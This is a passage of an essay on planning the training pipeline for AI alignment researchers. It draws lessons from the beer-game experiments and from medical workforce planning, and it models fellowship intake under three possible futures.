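If 10% of researchers leave each year, the 600 will have shrunk to 437 by the time the first trainees finish. Filling the other 563 posts takes about 1,125 trainees if half of them take posts. After that, the funder needs only 200 trainees a year to replace leavers. So even a planner who does everything right has to cut intake by more than 80% after the first year, or accept reaching the target later.

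### The beer game

John Sterman has studied how people handle orders that haven't arrived yet, and in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987) he compares the problem to ordering dinner. Someone who orders whenever they are hungry and forgets what they have already ordered will ask for another meal each time the waiter passes.

The experiment used a board game about selling beer. In each team, four players ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each ordered from the next one up the chain and waited several weeks for delivery. They paid 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owed a customer. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. The factories' orders nevertheless rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week and then collapsed. Teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering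 rule.

Sterman fitted an equation to each player's orders. In simplified form, it is:

orders = expected sales + *a* × (target stock − present stock − *β* × beer on order)

Here *a* is how quickly the player tries to close the gap, and *β* is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The average *β* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. The players came from the 11 of 48 games with accurate enough records, and Sterman thinks this selection slightly favoured the better players.

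If the funder in the table counted 34% of the people in training, it would start 400 trainees, then 264, then 174, and end with about 1,440 researchers, which is still 440 too many.

Most players in Sterman's beer game blamed their customers. When he asked them to sketch customers' orders, they usually drew a boom followed by a slump, and many said better forecasts would have helped. But in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone the distribution of demand in advance, and orders still swung. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) reports that in many later experiments players ignored their outstanding orders even when the display showed them prominently.

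The players were students and executives with little at stake, and a foundation that tracks its commitments in a spreadsheet should do better. Sterman doesn't think real managers forget their own orders. In real markets, the problem is that companies don't know what their competitors have ordered. Office construction and farming, where investments take a long time to pay off and nobody knows what everyone else has started, are among the least stable markets. Alignment funders are in much the same position. If four funders each see the same gap of 400 researchers and count only their own trainees, they will start training 1,600 people in total.

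### Planners who revise

Some health systems try to limit errors by planning again every few years. Roberfroid and colleagues compared a 1992 projection of the number of physicians in France with later counts, and found that it was off by 0.4% after two years, 2% after seven and 7.4% after twelve. This suggests that making a new projection every two or three years can improve accuracy even with the same method, because each projection doesn't have to look as far ahead.

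The Netherlands has the best-known system for planning how many medical specialists to train. The Capaciteitsorgaan, an advisory body set up in 1999 that includes doctors, insurers and training institutions, recommends an intake and revises its advice about every three years. It estimates how many posts are unfilled and projects demand from population, disease and changes in how doctors work. It then calculates the intake that would balance supply and demand in a chosen future year. The government decides how many places to fund and sometimes departs from the advice.

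Van Greuningen and colleagues reviewed the first ten years of Dutch workforce planning for general practitioners and thought it plausible that planning had kept supply and demand in balance. That wording seems about right, since nobody knows how many GPs the Netherlands would have had without the plan. The Netherlands is also an easy case for planning because it is small, keeps good registers and trains GPs in three years.

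Scheduling regular revisions to a workforce plan guarantees little, as England's experience shows. In 2023 the NHS published a fifteen-year workforce plan that would double medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031, and promised to update it every two years. The plan assumed that productivity would rise by 1.5% to 2% a year. If it rose by only 0.5%, the same amount of care would take 16% more staff after fifteen years than at 1.5%. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reviewed the model in 2024, thought some of the assumptions optimistic, and wanted the NHS to be more open about the uncertainty. In July 2025 a new government announced that the NHS would have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected, and that another workforce plan would follow. By then, a student who had started medical school because of the 2023 plan still had about three years left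 to study.

The OECD's 2013 review of 26 projection models from 18 countries also recommended regular updates. Most of those models covered one profession at a time, and AAMC still finds this weakness in American models. An alignment planner could make the same mistake by projecting the number of researchers without considering research managers or the AI agents that do some of the researchers' work.

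### Rules for an uncertain field

**Planners should publish a range and revise it every year.** Roberfroid and colleagues cite a Canadian projection that the number of physicians per person would fall by 31% over 25 years. Other researchers calculated that if need fell by 1% a year and productivity rose by 1%, the ratio would effectively rise by 27%. Publishing only one of these figures would have hidden how much the forecast depended on two small assumptions. A planner can go ahead with an intake of 200 if it looks reasonable at both ends of the range, and otherwise knows which assumption to investigate. Annual revision suits fellowships, which run at least once a year, better than doctorates.

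**Counting everyone in the pipeline** is the rule with the best experimental support, though the experiments were about supplying beer rather than training people. The count has to include people trained elsewhere. Belgium planned on 700 new physicians a year, 100 of them from abroad. After the European Union expanded in 2004, arrivals grew quickly, and by 2007 Belgium was issuing 430 visas a year to foreign physicians. Its limit on medical students may have contributed to the increase, because hospitals were short of junior staff.

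**One rule is to prefer short training that can be extended.** A short course leaves fewer people in the pipeline when plans change. In principle, a funder can also learn more about the fellow and the job market before paying for an extension. In practice, extensions are common. Most MATS fellows get one, and *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows on that programme continued for up to six months. If those shares don't change with the job market, the programmes are just longer than advertised. Short training also doesn't produce research leads, so a plan that applies this rule everywhere will have too few of them.

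One rule is to recruit experienced people from other fields. Besides Anthropic's residency, Larkin lists M3, a new fellowship for senior security professionals. Until such programmes have a track record, a planner shouldn't rely on them for more than a small part of the target.

**Funders should commit the money for a trainee's whole course.** The evidence for this comes mostly from cases where funding fell through, as when FTX's collapse took away grants that organisations had counted on. At $50,000 a year, twenty doctoral students cost $6 million over six years. A funder who can't set that aside should admit fewer students. Students who leave early for an alignment job should be able to take the remaining money with them, so that nobody stays in a doctorate just because it is paid for.

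**A good plan keeps people in reserve as well as money.** When New York asked for medical volunteers in March 2020, more than 90,000 came forward, according to AAMC, but hospitals still had to improvise ways to recruit and train them. An alignment funder could cheaply keep a list of former fellows who took other jobs, pay for an occasional refresher and ask each year who would come back, though nobody has tested whether they would.

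A funder should decide in advance what will make it expand or cut intake. Otherwise it can explain away bad news until another cohort has started. Roberfroid and colleagues list possible signals, such as vacancies, overtime, pay and underemployment, and warn that none is reliable alone. Overtime, for example, may only mean that a manager plans badly. They also point out that a signal needs a threshold. One rule with a threshold would be to cut intake if trained people outnumber openings by two to one and budgets aren't growing.

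### How specialised are the trainees?

It also helps to teach skills that stay useful when research agendas change, because agendas can change faster than people can retrain. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved over about a year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress. Someone who spent 2024 learning only the older approach would have found one important employer less interested in it, but they would still have known how to run experiments on a model's internals, a skill the team presumably still wanted.

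In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each with its research themes. The tagged list is one way to see where the field is placing its trainees. Garg thinks of each project as a senior researcher's bet, so the full list shows what the field is betting on.

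A planner could turn such a list into a single measure of concentration:

effective number of themes = 1 ÷ sum of the squared shares

If six themes each have a sixth of the projects, the effective number of themes is 6. If one theme has half the projects and the other five have a tenth each, it is 3.3. A fall in this number from one year to the next would mean that more newcomers depended on the same agenda.

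One year's list can't show a trend, though, and it can't show how specialised each person is, since a field can be diverse even if each of its members knows only one thing. The list also shows projects on offer, some of which may attract nobody, and it counts a part-time SPAR project the same as a full-time one at MATS. Finding out how specialised trainees are becoming would require following the same people through their second and third projects. Fellows who move easily between themes are probably learning something general.

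MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including theory, security and founding new organisations, which is some evidence that programmes are dividing up the work. Separate tracks help match fellows with mentors, but they make transferable skills easier to neglect. Given what AI agents still do badly, the most useful skill to teach everyone is probably how to tell whether a result is real.

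### What funders and companies can each do

A funder can pay for whole courses, keep a reserve and refuse to expand a programme whose graduates can't find work. It can also pay for the jobs that come after training, at least in nonprofits and universities. But it can't make an AI company hire anyone, and it usually learns about a hiring freeze when fellows ask for extensions.

Companies know their own hiring plans much earlier than funders do. A company could help most by publishing a range for next year's alignment hiring, with separate figures for junior and senior posts, before fellowships choose their cohorts. Even an inaccurate range could be better than the guesses funders use now. Competitors shouldn't agree on hiring numbers or pay, because that could break competition law, but each could report its plans to an independent body that publishes only totals.

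A company can also adjust without waiting for trainees, by moving engineers between teams, giving senior staff time to mentor, and keeping some junior posts for people who check the work of AI agents. Companies can also provide computing power, which trainees lack. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for safety work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits don't cover living expenses, so they work best for people whose salary comes from someone else.

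### Should anyone coordinate this?

A decent argument against a shared plan is that nobody knows which research will matter, so it may be better for many funders to make different bets. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spaceflight, and 26 teams spent a total of more than $100 million trying to win it. No planning committee would have approved most of those teams. A coordinator for alignment would also be working with figures that may miss a third or more of the field.

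The strongest objection to a shared plan is that everyone who follows it makes the same error. Suppose five funders each estimate how many trainees are needed, and each is typically wrong by 40%. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the five estimates will typically be wrong by about 18%. If all five follow one plan based on a single such estimate, the error will typically still be 40%. The danger is greater in alignment than it was in American medicine, because so much of the philanthropic money comes from one funder.

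But funders who plan separately may still make the same mistakes. If all five start from the same spreadsheet of organisations and talk to the same few employers, averaging their forecasts won't help much. Planning separately also doesn't help with the pipeline that none of them can see. And a prize leaves most of the burden with those who lose, which is easier to justify for companies than for 25-year-olds choosing a career.

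The two sides can agree on a good deal if funders share facts but decide separately. Funders could publish how many people they are training, for how long and in what subjects, without agreeing on a target. One could then fund theory and another evaluations, each knowing what the other had started. Publishing these facts may not be enough, since players in the beer game ignored orders they could see. Each funder would still have to put the number of people in training into a formula and follow the result, or explain publicly why it hadn't.

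### One plan in three futures

Suppose a funder wants the field to grow from 600 filled posts at the start of 2027 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, or 100 new posts a year. Training takes one year, 10% of researchers leave each year, and 160 trained people are already available for 2027. The funder therefore plans to start 170 trainees in January 2027, then 180, 190 and 200 over the next three years. It also pays for 20 doctoral students a year and sets aside $6 million for each group.

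The funder announces in advance what would make it cut intake. If trained people looking for work outnumber the year's expected openings by more than two to one, and employers confirm that they don't plan to add posts, intake drops to 40. The funder keeps some intake because a programme that closes loses its staff and mentors. AI Safety Camp came close to closing, and supporters argued for saving it in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, where one former participant praised its five-year record. It survived, and *AI Safety Camp 11* announced another round for January to April 2026.

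All three futures are the same until early 2028, just after that year's 180 trainees have started.

- **Slow progress:** AI remains a tool that researchers direct, and employers add posts as planned.
- **Fast automation:** Employers spend as much on alignment as before but buy computing with it. They add no posts and don't replace people who leave.
- **Funding collapse:** Employers cut posts by 30% in 2028, from 700 to 490. After that they replace leavers but don't grow.

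The table assumes that nobody gives up looking for work, so the real queues would be shorter.

| Future | Posts at end of 2030 | Looking for work, original intake | Looking for work, with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Fast automation | 510 | 740 | 430 |
| Funding collapse | 490 | 782 | 472 |

In the slow future, the 200 people have just finished training when employers have 200 openings for them in 2031. In the other two futures, the signal keeps 310 people from queuing for a small number of jobs. It doesn't help those who had started or finished training before the change. Under fast automation, there are 350 such people by the end of 2028, and there would be more if training took longer.

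Fast automation and a funding collapse set off the same signal but call for different responses. Under fast automation, the funder still has money and could use what it saves on training to pay some of the 350 to check agents' results. Doctoral students who started in 2027 would be two years in, and the funder should offer to let them take their remaining funding to a job where they could contribute sooner.

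In the funding collapse, jobs matter more than training. About 70 people leave in 2028 anyway, so employers lay off 140. At $200,000 a post, a reserve of $28 million would keep those 140 employed for a year, provided that the funder hadn't invested it in AI companies. It is harder to decide whether to spend the money set aside for doctoral students on jobs too. About $9 million of it would be left at the end of 2028, enough to save 45 posts for a year. If the funder keeps its promise to the students, those 45 researchers lose their jobs, which is a drawback of committing money in advance. The argument for keeping the promise is that future students won't believe the next one if the funder breaks it.

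A nervous funder does the most damage in the slow future. Suppose hiring is briefly weak in 2028 and the funder cuts the 2029 intake to 40 without asking employers about their plans. In 2030, employers have 190 openings and 40 people to fill them, and the field ends the year with 850 researchers instead of 1,000. The funder could make up most of the shortfall within a year or two by raising intake again. If it had also cancelled the doctoral places, the resulting shortage of graduates wouldn't appear until 2035.
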